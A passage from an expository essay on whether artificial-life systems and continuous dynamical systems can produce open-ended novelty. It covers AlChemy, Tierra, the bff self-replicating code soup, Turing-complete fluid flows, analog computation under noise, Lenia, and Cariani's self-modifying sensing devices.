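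Fontana and Buss compare this sequence with the history of life, from molecules that copy themselves to bacteria-like cells, and then to cells with nuclei, which contain the descendants of other cells. Their sequence arose without natural selection. The members of a Level 1 organisation come and go while the relations between them persist, much as a body replaces its molecules. This makes the organisation a better candidate for a new level than a rigid block of triangles.

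### Running AlChemy again

Three decades later, in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) got the original code working on modern computers and ran it many more times. In one Level 1 run of 500,000 collisions, four functions outlasted a thousand random ones. All four had appeared within a few hundred collisions, and after about 35,000 they were the only functions left. Every permitted reaction among them produced one of the four.

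At Level 0, Mathis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with copying allowed, each for six million collisions, and added 100 random functions after every million. Copiers should have taken over, and many runs did end with only a few functions. Surprisingly, some kept tens or hundreds, and one settled at about 380 and was unaffected by the additions. To test whether these populations had survived only because no copiers had turned up, they replaced a large share of the functions with the identity function, which copies whatever it is applied to. Replacing 90% of the functions destroyed only a minority of the organisations, though the survivors often bore little resemblance to what they had been before.

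Level 2 was much harder to reproduce. Mathis and colleagues merged 455 pairs of Level 1 organisations from separate runs and let each mixture react for a million collisions. They compared the result with each original by dividing the number of functions they shared by the number of distinct functions across the two.

| Outcome of the merger | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither organisation survived | About 68% |
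| One survived | About 27% |
| Both survived | About 5% |

Even the 5% depends on a lenient standard, since any score above 0.1 counted as survival. Mathis and colleagues did not look for Level 2 organisations that form by themselves within one run, and they say some of their Level 1 results may have been such organisations. In this chemistry, Level 1 organisations commonly form, but joining finished ones to make a Level 2 organisation usually fails.

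The results also depended on how the program generated the initial random functions. The original generator tends to make functions that take a long series of inputs. When Mathis and colleagues used a generator that makes bushier expressions, the runs rapidly collapsed to the identity function, even though copying was forbidden. The choice of generator therefore decided whether any organisation appeared, although neither generator specifies one.

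Görnerup and Crutchfield (2007), in *Primordial Evolution in the Finitary Process Soup*, offer a clue to why such systems stop innovating. They traced the ancestry of every machine in a population of 100 small machines that combine to make new ones. At first new types displaced nearly all the original ones, but innovation then slowed and stopped because the remaining machines could only produce one another. This closure lets the set maintain itself but also prevents it from producing anything new. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) tries to direct AlChemy from outside by testing the functions and steering the population towards useful programs, so people choose the goal, as they do in Avida.

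### Replicators from random bytes

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* mentions that John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in the Lisp language. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), a team at Google and the University of Chicago, investigated whether such programs would arise in a soup of random code with no goal. They used a language called bff, based on Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny language. Their soup contains 131,072 tapes of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the machine skips the others, so a random tape has two or three instructions on average.

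The instructions move two heads along the tape, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code until a byte is zero. The simulation joins two randomly chosen tapes end to end, runs them as a single program for at most 8,192 steps, cuts them apart and returns them to the soup. A program can overwrite its partner or itself while it runs, but nothing in the set-up rewards copying.

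One replicator from these runs copies itself with a four-instruction loop. One head starts at the first byte of the joined tape and moves right, while the other starts at the last byte and moves left. Each pass copies one byte from the first head to the second, and after 64 passes the second tape holds a reversed copy of the first. The original reads the same in both directions, so the reversed copy also works.

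To detect a takeover automatically, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured how varied the soup's bytes are and subtracted the soup's compressed size, both in bits per byte. Random bytes score about zero because they are as varied as possible but don't compress. A soup with thousands of copies of one tape of 64 different bytes scores about 6, because each byte has 6 bits of variety but the soup compresses to almost nothing.

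They made 1,000 runs of each of four kinds.

| Kind of run | Rounds of pairing | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random start, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| One handwritten replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The short runs had far fewer takeovers than they would have had if replicators were usually present from the beginning. Removing mutation also did not reduce takeovers nearly as much as it would have if mutation made the replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

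The choice of language affects whether replicators appear. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none appeared in billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a variant designed to make copying easier. When they put a handwritten replicator into either soup, it often took over, so SUBLEQ can sustain replicators even though they rarely if ever arise in it on their own.

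### Does interaction find the replicators?

In July 2026 some of the same researchers corrected their own explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), working in *BFF*, used a test that detects a replicator directly, before any takeover. The test runs a program next to a tape of random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and continues this way for five generations on several separate branches. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied reliably.

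They used it to compare the interacting soup with the plainest possible search, which makes random tapes and tests each one.

| Source of the tapes | Tapes tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random, all 256 byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with bytes as common as those bff writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
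| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads one tape apart, so that each byte goes to the matching position on the other tape. Random search with this mixture needed about one fiftieth as many tests as the interacting soup. When the search changed only one byte in 200 at a time, more slowly than the soup itself changes, it needed 1.9 million tests and was still faster than the soup.

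Interaction is therefore not an especially powerful way of finding replicators, although it was about six times as fast as random search that used an untuned mixture. The researchers chose the best mixtures because they knew what a replicator needs, and the soup had no such help. The third row shows that interaction, among other things, fills the soup with a mixture of bytes about 17 times richer in replicators than the one it began with.

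In an essay for Nautilus, Blaise Agüera y Arcas proposed a more ambitious account, in which fragments of code that copy imperfectly join to form full replicators, as bacteria once joined to form more complex cells. Knierim and colleagues, who include Agüera y Arcas, tested this by cancelling interactions that combined too many previously separate pieces. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tighter limits. They appeared in some runs even when all copying was forbidden and programs could only add and subtract. A first replicator can form without interaction, but the restrictions stopped replicators from taking over the soup because spreading requires it.

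The Nautilus essay also describes what happens after a takeover. The number of operations per interaction rises from a few to thousands, and extra replicators arise inside the tapes and can protect their hosts from mutation. In a related experiment with instructions for the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, the first wave of replicators used one copying method until others spread using the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory. Open-ended evolution would look like this at the beginning, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call their evidence for growing complexity anecdotal, and the block-copying instructions were in the processor from the start.

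### How to measure continuing novelty

Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*, report that researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of open-endedness. Groß and McMullin propose the informal criterion that large-scale behaviour should keep showing novelty for much longer than a typical simulation lasts. This leaves an observer to decide what counts as novelty.

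Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and others devised a statistical test that needs less judgement. Each component, such as a type of gene or organism, has a counter that goes up while it persists. To tell useful components from lucky ones, they compare the run with a "shadow" run in which survival is random. Evolution counts as unbounded if significant new components keep arriving and the counters' combined total keeps growing. The fossil record passed the test, but the artificial systems that Bedau's group first compared with it did not.

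In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that one artificial system, Geb, had passed the test for unbounded evolution. Geb is a simulated world of agents whose neural networks evolve. This shows that a program can keep producing components that selection favours, at least for the length of the runs. But the test counts persistent components regardless of what they do, so passing it is not evidence that the components have grown more complex or formed a new level of organisation.

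More recent work uses machine learning to evaluate simulations. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model trained on images and text, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The method searches for simulation rules whose results match a written description, or whose later frames remain unlike the earlier ones. It found previously unseen forms in simulated flocks and in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. It also found cellular automata that, like the Game of Life, score as open-ended. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses such models to guide the search in Lenia towards runs that stay novel.

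These searches remove much of the trial and error from choosing rules. They also use a model instead of a human observer to judge novelty, so a frame counts as novel only if the model represents it as different from earlier ones. A high score can mislead, since the Game of Life scores highly even though any run on a finite grid eventually repeats. Each simulation the search finds also still runs under a single set of rules throughout.

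### Programs that can compute anything in a world that cannot change

In Groß and McMullin's terms, Tierra's creatures are open agents because mutation can rewrite their programs, but the memory, the reaper and the routine that shares out processor time are closed.

This is why predators cannot evolve in Tierra. No creature can attack another, and killing would not help it anyway, because a dead creature's memory returns to a common pool that any creature can use. A designer could add an instruction for killing and a rule that gives the victim's memory to the killer, but the environment would still have nothing, such as sand, for prey to hide in.

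According to Groß and McMullin, some parts of the world cannot evolve, and the creatures can affect one another only through a fixed set of channels, however sophisticated their internal calculations become. Ray had already written that the operating system and the instructions would together determine which relations between creatures, such as predation, were possible.

Adams, Jacopin and colleagues' discussion of constraints raises the same problem. A living cell's membrane holds its contents together, and those contents maintain the membrane. If the cell dies, the membrane breaks down. Tierra's creatures also have what Ray called a membrane, but this is a rule, enforced by the operating system, that no creature may write in another's memory. The creatures do nothing to maintain it, so they can neither lose it nor evolve a better one.

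The bff soup removes some of these constraints. It has no reaper, no protected memory and no built-in reproduction, and one tape destroys another by writing over it. But the simulation always joins two tapes at a time, and every tape has exactly 64 bytes. A tape can therefore never hold more than 512 bits, however long the soup runs, and anything more complex would have to be a group of tapes.

Groß and McMullin show that certain kinds of interaction can never occur in Tierra, but not that the remaining kinds must run out. Nobody put parasites into Tierra. They arose through a search rule that Ray had introduced for another purpose. A world with fixed channels of interaction might keep producing new uses for them for a very long time, and Groß and McMullin call the reason for Tierra's plateau an open question.

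### Have the runs been too small or too short?

A simpler explanation is that evolution needs more room and time than anyone has given it. A creature of the ancestor's size has to copy 80 instructions to reproduce, so Standish's run of six billion instructions had room for at most 75 million births of such creatures, or about 100,000 generations in a soup of 750. By comparison, a gram of soil can contain a billion bacteria, and life on Earth has had about four billion years to evolve.

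Some results favour this explanation, because more computing revealed something that a small experiment would have missed. Mathis and colleagues found AlChemy's large unfiltered organisations only when they ran a thousand simulations. In bff, one random tape in 29 million contains a replicator, so only about one soup in 220 would start with one, and a researcher who tried a few short runs would probably see nothing.

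Those cases show a first replicator or a first organisation appearing, but the difficulty in Tierra is what happens afterwards. Groß and McMullin report that larger Tierra worlds were not much more interesting than small ones. In Standish's run, the later types were simpler than the earlier ones, so there was no slow growth in complexity that a longer run could continue. No finite experiment can rule out a rare breakthrough in a longer run. But more time would not give a Tierra creature a way to kill its neighbour, or remove the mathematical bound on the sophistication of a closed program's output.

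In other experiments, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues removed the 64-byte limit by replacing the separate tapes with one tape of 65,536 bytes, and used a version of the programming language Forth. Replicators that could fill the whole tape emerged after about 180 billion instructions, roughly a minute of computing. These replicators could have grown much longer, but they generally remained similar to the first ones, and the most stable were among the shortest.

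## Do continuous dynamical systems escape the argument?

Most of the artificial worlds above give their parts a fixed set of separate values, such as alive and dead. Some scientists and philosophers think this is the real obstacle to novelty. They say the fixed-rules argument applies to symbols but not to living things, which are continuous dynamical systems. The state of such a system varies smoothly, following differential equations. In their view, a program can only rearrange the symbols its designer gave it, whereas a continuous system can become unstable and settle into a stable pattern it didn't have before.

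### Patterns that grow out of instability

A well-known example is Alan Turing's 1952 proposal that two chemicals can produce spots or stripes in a uniform tissue if they react with each other and spread at different speeds. In the usual version, one chemical promotes its own production and that of a second chemical, which suppresses the first and spreads faster. A small chance excess of the first chemical then grows, while the second suppresses growth around it. The uniform state becomes unstable, and a regularly spaced pattern replaces it. Turing's equations include terms for the reactions and the rates of spread, but no term for spots or stripes.

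Theorists of self-organisation see such cases as a general model of how order arises. In *Selected Self-Organization and Evolutionary Constructivism*, Rocha defines self-organisation as the tendency of a system with many parts to move, without outside interference, from random starting conditions to an attractor, which may be a particular state, a cycle or a small region of its possible states. Rocha counts cellular automata among the systems that do this, so self-organisation alone doesn't separate nature from programs. Anyone making this reply must also claim that continuity makes a difference.

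The philosopher Tim van Gelder defended a related claim about minds, the dynamical hypothesis, which holds that people and animals think by being dynamical systems, not digital computers. In a digital computer, what happens next depends only on which symbols are present, and the distance between symbols has no meaning. In a dynamical system, distances and rates matter. For example, a planet accelerates more strongly the closer it is to the sun.

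One of van Gelder's examples is Scott Kelso's work on finger movements. People who wag both index fingers slowly can move them together or alternately. As they speed up, the alternating pattern becomes unstable, and past a certain speed they slip into moving both fingers together. When they slow down again, the alternating pattern becomes possible only at a lower speed than the one at which it broke down. A single differential equation for the timing difference between the fingers reproduces these effects without any instruction to switch.

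In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, Mitchell replied to van Gelder that a full account of thinking needs both dynamics and computation. She doubts that making computation analog is the key, and thinks it matters more to understand how structures that process information can emerge in dynamical systems. Van Gelder's hypothesis is about natural minds and does not cover artificial ones. Anyone using it against the fixed-rules argument would also need to show that the stable patterns are new in a sense that no program can match.

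### One stable state becomes two

The simplest equation with this behaviour is

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *x*³.

Here d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which *x* changes, and *r* is a number that somebody sets from outside. A rough physical example is a plastic ruler standing upright on a table while someone presses down on its top end. The variable *x* is how far the ruler bows to one side, and *r* rises with the pressure. Under light pressure the ruler stays straight and springs back if nudged, but under heavy pressure it bows to the left or right and stays there.

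The system is at rest when *rx* − *x*³ = 0, that is, when *x* = 0 or *x*² = *r*. If *r* is negative, the only resting state is zero, because no real number has a negative square. If *r* is positive, there are two more, at plus and minus the square root of *r*. At *r* = 0.25 they are 0.5 and −0.5.

A resting state is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. The sign of the rate of change shows which way *x* moves.

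| *x* | Rate of change when *r* = −0.25 | Rate of change when *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +0.366 | +0.066 |
| −0.4 | +0.164 | −0.036 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.164 | +0.036 |
| 0.6 | −0.366 | −0.066 |

When *r* = −0.25, every positive *x* falls and every negative *x* rises, so *x* always moves towards zero. When *r* = 0.25, *x* rises from 0.4 and falls from 0.6, in both cases moving towards 0.5. Negative values move towards −0.5 in the same way. Zero is still a resting state, but it is now unstable. Starting from 0.1, *x* takes about 13 units of time to reach 0.49.

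Mathematicians call such a change in the number or stability of resting states a bifurcation. The equation is symmetric, so if *x* is exactly zero when *r* becomes positive, it stays at zero, like a perfectly straight ruler under a perfectly centred load. Real rulers always have some small flaw or tremor, which determines which of the two shapes allowed by the equation the ruler takes.

### Were the new states there from the start?

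Anyone who knows the equation can calculate the resting states for every value of *r* with a square root, without running a simulation, so they aren't even weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Turing's patterns are harder to predict, and people can often find their final form only by simulation, but that makes them weakly emergent in the same way as the R-pentomino's debris.

The value 0.5 is not new either. When *r* = −0.25, a system that starts at 0.6 passes through 0.5 on its way down to zero. The difference now is that the system stays at 0.5.

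This change might still count as creative novelty in Cariani's sense, depending on the frame. If an observer takes the ruler's stable states as primitives, the ruler has gone from one primitive to two, and no arrangement of a single state gives a second. An observer who takes all values of *x* as primitives sees nothing new, but Cariani holds that moving to a lower-level frame changes the definition of the system. Engineers also choose a frame when they treat the two stable states of an ordinary memory cell, a continuous electronic circuit, as the symbols 0 and 1.

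However, a program can produce the same result. If it repeatedly adds 0.1 × (*rx* − *x*³) to *x*, with *r* = 0.25, it brings *x* from 0.1 to 0.49 in about 130 steps. If the observer may take stable states as primitives, the program also gained one when its user raised *r*. If the observer has to take the computer's number format as the frame, the program gained nothing. But the matching frame for the ruler is then every value of *x*, so the ruler gained nothing either. In both cases, an instability alone doesn't distinguish the ruler from the program.

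The equation also has no term that changes *r*. An observer who doesn't know about *r* will see the model fail when the ruler bows, and will have to add a dimension to repair it, as with the glider that came from outside the window. A second equation, such as d*r*/d*t* = 0.01, makes *r* rise on its own, but *r* then passes zero at a predictable time, and the two equations are as fixed as Conway's rule.

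Rocha agrees that attractors belong to a new level of description, because the equations that govern the parts don't distinguish stable states from unstable ones. He prefers to think of emergence relative to a model as an observer switching between models that explain different things, rather than as one model failing. But he denies that self-organisation can go on producing novelty by itself. A system is limited to the attractors it has, and even a chaotic attractor, on which the system never repeats itself, takes up only a small part of the possible states. The system can gain new attractors only if its structure changes. In Rocha's examples, something outside the self-organising system guides that change, such as a training procedure that adjusts a neural network's connections, or an environment that selects among random variations.

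### Fluids that carry out computations

A defender of the reply could instead argue that continuous systems can do things that no program can. Work since 1990 has shown that some of these systems can do everything programs can, and that they share one of programs' limits.

Cristopher Moore found a way to turn a Turing machine into the motion of a point, which González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025) explain in *Universality in computable dynamical systems*. The construction encodes the tape in 0s and 1s, with the machine's internal state as a few extra digits beside the head. The part of the tape from the head rightward becomes a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the part to the left becomes a number *y*, so the whole configuration is one point in a square. The numbers are written in base three, with the digit 2 standing for the symbol 1, to keep the points for different tapes well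 apart.

Suppose the right-hand part starts 1, 0, 1 and then contains only 0s. Then *x* = 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 = 20/27. The head reads a 1 because *x* lies in the right-hand third of the interval. Replacing that 1 with a 0 subtracts 2/3 from *x*. If the machine keeps the 1 and moves one place to the right, the first digit moves from *x* to the front of *y*, so *x* becomes 3*x* − 2 = 2/9 and *y* becomes (*y* + 2)/3. Moving the head stretches the square threefold in one direction and squeezes it threefold in the other, which leaves areas unchanged. The machine's whole table becomes a finite list of blocks to stretch, squeeze and move. Moore called these maps generalized shifts.

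Water hardly compresses, so a fluid could carry out a map that preserves area. If the square lies across a ring-shaped channel, a current can take each particle once round the ring and bring it back to the point that the map assigns to it. Every lap then performs one step of the computation. Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed such currents for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The currents are steady, so the speed and direction of flow at each place never change. A particle reaches a certain region exactly when the machine halts, so if the machine is universal, no general method can predict which particles will get there.

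Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, extended the result to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, for every value of the viscosity. Instead of ordinary space, they start from a suitable curved three-dimensional space and deform its distances until the current they want satisfies the equations. In a press release, *Fluids such as water, air and volcanic lava can have unpredictable trajectories* (2026), the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya suggests that this might explain why rubber ducks lost in the Pacific in 1992 never came ashore where forecasters expected them. The theorem gives little support to that idea, since it doesn't show that a real ocean has this kind of geometry or currents.

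Later work has brought the result closer to ordinary space. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) describes a group of papers about fluids, from the hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. They prove that a procedure can turn any Turing machine and its input into a smooth force that stirs a fluid, initially at rest, so that a marked particle enters a chosen region if and only if the machine halts. One version works in ordinary three-dimensional space with a force confined to a limited region. Xie notes that the proofs need exact positions and allow no error.

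In each construction somebody still supplies the program, encoding it in the geometry of the space or in the force. González-Prieto and colleagues describe another version, in which tubes are glued together in the pattern of the machine's table, so that a particle leaves at the far end if the computation finishes and circulates forever if it doesn't. These flows show that continuous systems can simulate programs and be just as hard to predict, but not that a continuous system can go beyond what its designer put in.

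The source of the undecidability also matters. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025), which proves that a ball bouncing around a flat table can simulate a universal Turing machine, warns that a careless definition can hide the undecidability in the description of the system. For example, if a point's position already encodes a list of which programs halt, and the system only reads out that list, then predicting the output is undecidable even though the motion is trivial. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) likewise finds important differences between computing fluids and systems that emulate a universal Turing machine in the paper's formal sense.

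Universality may also be rare in systems that aren't designed to have it. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) studies the rule that replaces *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*), a textbook model of a population with limited food. Time moves in steps, but *x* is continuous. The paper reports that universality that comes from the dynamics itself is a "zero-measure phenomenon", meaning that a randomly chosen member of the family has probability zero of showing it.

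### When the equations break down

The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that if a fluid can run any program, someone might design a starting state that drives it to a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. Whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow this was one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-written proof that they do when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner while its centre speeds up.

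In Life every grid has a next grid, so a run can't end the way the smooth Navier–Stokes solution does here. OpenAI notes that to continue modelling the fluid, one would have to follow individual particles. An observer would then need new categories, which is what emergence relative to a model requires. But the Navier–Stokes equations don't produce the particles; physicists add them because they already know what fluids consist of. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe it at the singularity, and no new structure has to form when that happens.

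### Computing with exact real numbers

Continuous systems have one theoretical advantage over programs. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single position can hold more information than any finite tape.

One such system doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. In binary, each step moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. If the digits of the starting number came from an endless series of coin tosses, the system reveals one toss at every step. The rule is simple and deterministic, yet the complexity of its output grows by about a bit per step. The log *t* bound on a program's output doesn't prevent this, because the starting state already contains infinitely many bits, which the system reveals without adding any.

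The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, working with Eduardo Sontag, proved that neural networks with exact real numbers as connection strengths can, given enough time, compute functions that no Turing machine can. For example, if all programs are numbered, there is a number whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program can print all of that number's digits. To find out whether program 1,000 halts, a network with that number as a connection strength could double it 999 times, dropping the whole part each time, and then check whether the result is at least a half.

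This does not counter the fixed-rules argument, because the network returns what its designer put in. It finds the answer only because the answer was already in the number, and the designer would have had to know every digit to build the network.

The method also fails if the number is even slightly wrong, because every doubling doubles the error. With an error of one part in 10¹⁵, the network can read about 50 digits before the error makes them unreliable. Reading digit 1,000 would require an error smaller than about one part in 10³⁰¹.

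Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that any amount of noise reduces analog machines of this kind to the power of finite automata, which are weaker than Turing machines. This happens because the machine's states lie within a limited range, and noise blurs neighbouring ones together. If a voltage between 0 and 1 can be off by up to 0.01 either way, the machine can reliably distinguish only about 50 levels. Maass and Sontag later showed that under noise that follows a bell curve, the machines cannot even do everything a finite automaton can. Such noise can occasionally be large enough to knock the machine from any state to any other, so the machine gradually loses its memory.

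Ordinary computers cope with noise by pushing every voltage back towards one of two levels, much as the ruler returns to one of its two bowed shapes after a nudge. Their memory is also limited, so each is a finite automaton, as Cariani's definition of computation assumes. A noisy system needs unlimited room to match a Turing machine. According to *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, Daniel Graça and Ning Zhong proved that two smooth differential equations can simulate a Turing machine despite small errors if the variables may grow without limit.

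The match between continuous systems and programs extends to speed. *Characterizing time computational complexity classes with polynomial differential equations*, by Gozzi and Graça, describes several standard classes of problems using only differential equations built from addition and multiplication. One of these classes is EXPTIME, the problems that a computer can solve in exponentially growing time. *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (2026) treats P and PSPACE, the classes defined by polynomial limits on time and memory, for both the smooth flow and its approximation in discrete steps. In this theory, once errors are allowed for, continuous systems generally cannot compute anything that programs cannot.

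### Lenia and other continuous cellular automata

Artificial-life researchers have built continuous versions of the Game of Life. In 2011 Stephan Rafler published SmoothLife, in which a disc replaces each square cell and a ring replaces its eight neighbours. Its gliders can move in any direction, whereas Conway's glider can move only diagonally.

Bert Wang-Chak Chan's Lenia, introduced in 2018, is the best-known successor. Every cell has a value between 0 and 1. At each step the program takes a weighted average of the cells around it, with the most weight on a ring some distance away, and works out the cell's growth *G* from that average *u*:

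*G*(*u*) = 2 exp(−(*u* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) − 1.

Growth, *G*, lies between −1 and +1 and is highest when the average equals *μ*. The program adds a small fraction of *G* to the cell and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Orbium, one of Lenia's best-known creatures, is a rounded pattern that glides across the grid when *μ* = 0.15, *σ* = 0.015 and the fraction is 0.1.

| Average of the surroundings | Growth | Change to the cell in one step |
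|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.100 |
| 0.15 | +1.00 | +0.100 |
| 0.165 | +0.21 | +0.021 |
| 0.18 | −0.73 | −0.073 |

A cell grows only if its surroundings average between about 0.13 and 0.17. Orbium holds together because its shape keeps the average within that range in the right places. By changing *μ*, *σ* and the ring, Chan found more than 400 kinds of creature.

Lenia nevertheless runs as a digital program. If it uses 64-bit numbers on a 256 by 256 grid, its microstate has 4,194,304 bits. The number of possible microstates is enormous but finite, and the premises of the fixed-rules argument hold for Lenia exactly as they do for Life.

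Van Gelder answers this sort of objection by arguing that a computer can calculate the orbits of the planets, but that doesn't make the solar system a digital computer. The simulation is only a tool for studying the continuous system. This is a good answer for planets and brains, which exist apart from their simulations, but not for Lenia's creatures. There is no natural Orbium for the program to approximate, and every Orbium anybody has observed was a pattern in a computer's memory.

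Programs that run Lenia approach an ideal continuous system as they take smaller steps, but only for some creatures. Q. Tyrell Davis and Josh Bongard reported in 2022 that some moving patterns fall apart when the time step is too small as well as when it is too large, and that a single pattern may behave quite differently at different step sizes. Patterns that fall apart at small steps would not exist in a truly continuous Lenia, so any novelty they show is novelty in a digital program.

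### Equations with a fixed list of variables

Fontana and Buss think that differential equations have the worse problem. Consider the standard model of rabbits, *R*, and foxes, *F*:

d*R*/d*t* = *aR* − *bRF*

d*F*/d*t* = *cRF* − *dF*

The four constants give the rates at which rabbits breed, foxes catch rabbits, foxes gain from their catch, and foxes die. The two populations can rise and fall for ever, but a hawk, a new breed of rabbit, or a parasite that lives on foxes will never appear unless somebody adds a third equation.

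*The limits of dynamical systems*, a page about the AlChemy project, explains that each variable in a dynamical system measures a quantity, such as position or concentration, and the equations describe how these quantities change. The equations leave out the internal structure of the objects being measured. Fontana and Buss, in *The barrier of objects*, add that this omission made the approach so successful. A physicist can predict a planet's orbit without knowing what the planet is made of. But a cell survives by making its own parts, and a theory of that process must describe how one molecule builds another. Fontana and Buss therefore want to combine dynamical systems with the theory of computation, which already deals with objects that construct other objects, into "constructive dynamical systems". In AlChemy, two functions can react to produce a third that nobody had listed in advance.

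A defender of differential equations could write one equation for every possible object in advance and set most of the starting quantities to zero. For chains made from two kinds of unit and up to 20 units long, this takes 2,097,150 equations. For chains of up to 100 units, it takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰. A symbolic system only has to track the chains that exist.

Models that use continuous quantities also misrepresent the arrival of something new. In ordinary equations for chemical reactions, every substance that the reactions can eventually make is present from the first instant, though the amount may be far less than one molecule, so there is no moment when the first molecule appears. Ecologists know the same problem from models of rabies. In one model, a second wave of infection grew from about 10⁻¹⁸ of an infected fox per square kilometre.

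Equations for fields, such as those for Turing's chemicals or a moving fluid, are a better defence. A field has a value at every point in space, so new objects can appear as patterns in it without new variables. In the Gray–Scott model, which has just two chemicals, spots grow and divide in two, although no term in the equations represents a spot. But this is the same kind of achievement as Life's gliders. Cariani would call the spots new arrangements of the same two concentrations, just as he would call AlChemy's functions new arrangements of the same few symbols.

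Rocha thinks that living things gain their advantage by combining self-organisation with symbols. If an enzyme had to reproduce by having its parts copied directly, it would first have to unfold, and only molecules able to unfold could evolve. Cells avoid this difficulty by using von Neumann's method. They store a description of the enzyme in DNA, which is chemically inert enough that almost any sequence is as stable as any other. A protein of 100 amino acids, chosen from 20 kinds, can have any of about 10¹³⁰ sequences, and the cell can copy and translate the gene for each of them in the same way. This freedom comes from the symbols, not from self-organisation alone.

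The gene for such a protein has 300 letters, or 600 bits, and it specifies only the order of the amino acids. The chain folds into a working shape by itself, through continuous forces that the gene doesn't describe. Rocha concludes that the physical material allows a much shorter description but also limits what it can produce, since natural selection can only use forms that chains of amino acids can fold into. A complete formal description of the protein would have to include all those physical properties. In a simulated cell, the programmer has to write the rules of folding before anything can fold.

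## Can physical devices create what a program cannot?

Cariani wants machines to share the advantage of real proteins, which fold without a programmer. He thinks a program can get beyond its fixed set of symbols only if it is connected to something that isn't made of symbols.

### Three routes out of computation

*Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (Cariani, 2009) describes three ways to make the connection. A program can work with people, who may notice that a category is missing and add it. It can control sensors and effectors (parts that act on the world, such as motors) that it can rebuild. Or it can draw on continuous physical processes inside the machine, which may form new kinds of signal.

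An early example of the first route is Musicolour, a light show that responded to live music, which the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built in 1953. According to Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, it had up to eight sound filters, each with eight possible settings, which chose the patterns on the display. When the music became repetitive, the machine stopped responding to it and changed its settings in search of variety, so the musicians changed their playing. Nobody fixed in advance which sounds would go with which lights. But eight filters with eight settings each have only 8⁸ combinations, about 17 million, and anything new beyond those had to come from the musicians.

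The third route is Cariani's conjecture about brains. *Emergence of new signal-primitives in neural systems* (1997) proposes that neurons which encode information in the timing of their pulses can keep building new kinds of signal on top of existing ones. For example, a newly formed group of neurons might respond to one timing pattern, and this response might switch the animal's behaviour. The brain would have gained an internal sensor without any change to the eyes or ears.

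The physical experiments are mostly about the second route.

### Devices that change their own sensors

Cariani divides a robot into sensors, effectors and a control mechanism that links them, and he classifies devices by which of these parts can change with experience.

| Class of device | What experience can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | Most production-line robots |
| Adaptive in control | Which action follows which sensor reading | A robot that learned to tell from an object's size whether it was too heavy to lift |
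| Adaptive in sensing | The sensors or effectors themselves | The immune system, which varies its antibodies and multiplies those that bind best to an intruder |

Most learning machines belong to the middle class. The heavy-object robot was a Khepera, a small research robot that Bird, Layzell and colleagues use as an example in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. The standard Khepera has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings. Together they allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of readings, a 49-digit number, but no amount of learning would enable the robot to hear.

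Cariani says the third class of device gains "epistemic autonomy". The designer no longer has to foresee which features of the world will matter, because the device determines which ones it can detect by adjusting itself. This autonomy comes in degrees and needn't extend to goals, since a person may still decide what counts as success.

In a 1998 paper, Cariani illustrates the benefit with a machine that sorts A's from B's. His diagram plots each letter by two measured features, and no straight line separates the A's from the B's. He then adds a third feature, whether the letter is plain or outlined. This makes the diagram three-dimensional, and a flat surface now separates the two groups. Here is a small version with invented numbers.

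| Letter | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Outlined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | No |
| A | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | Yes |

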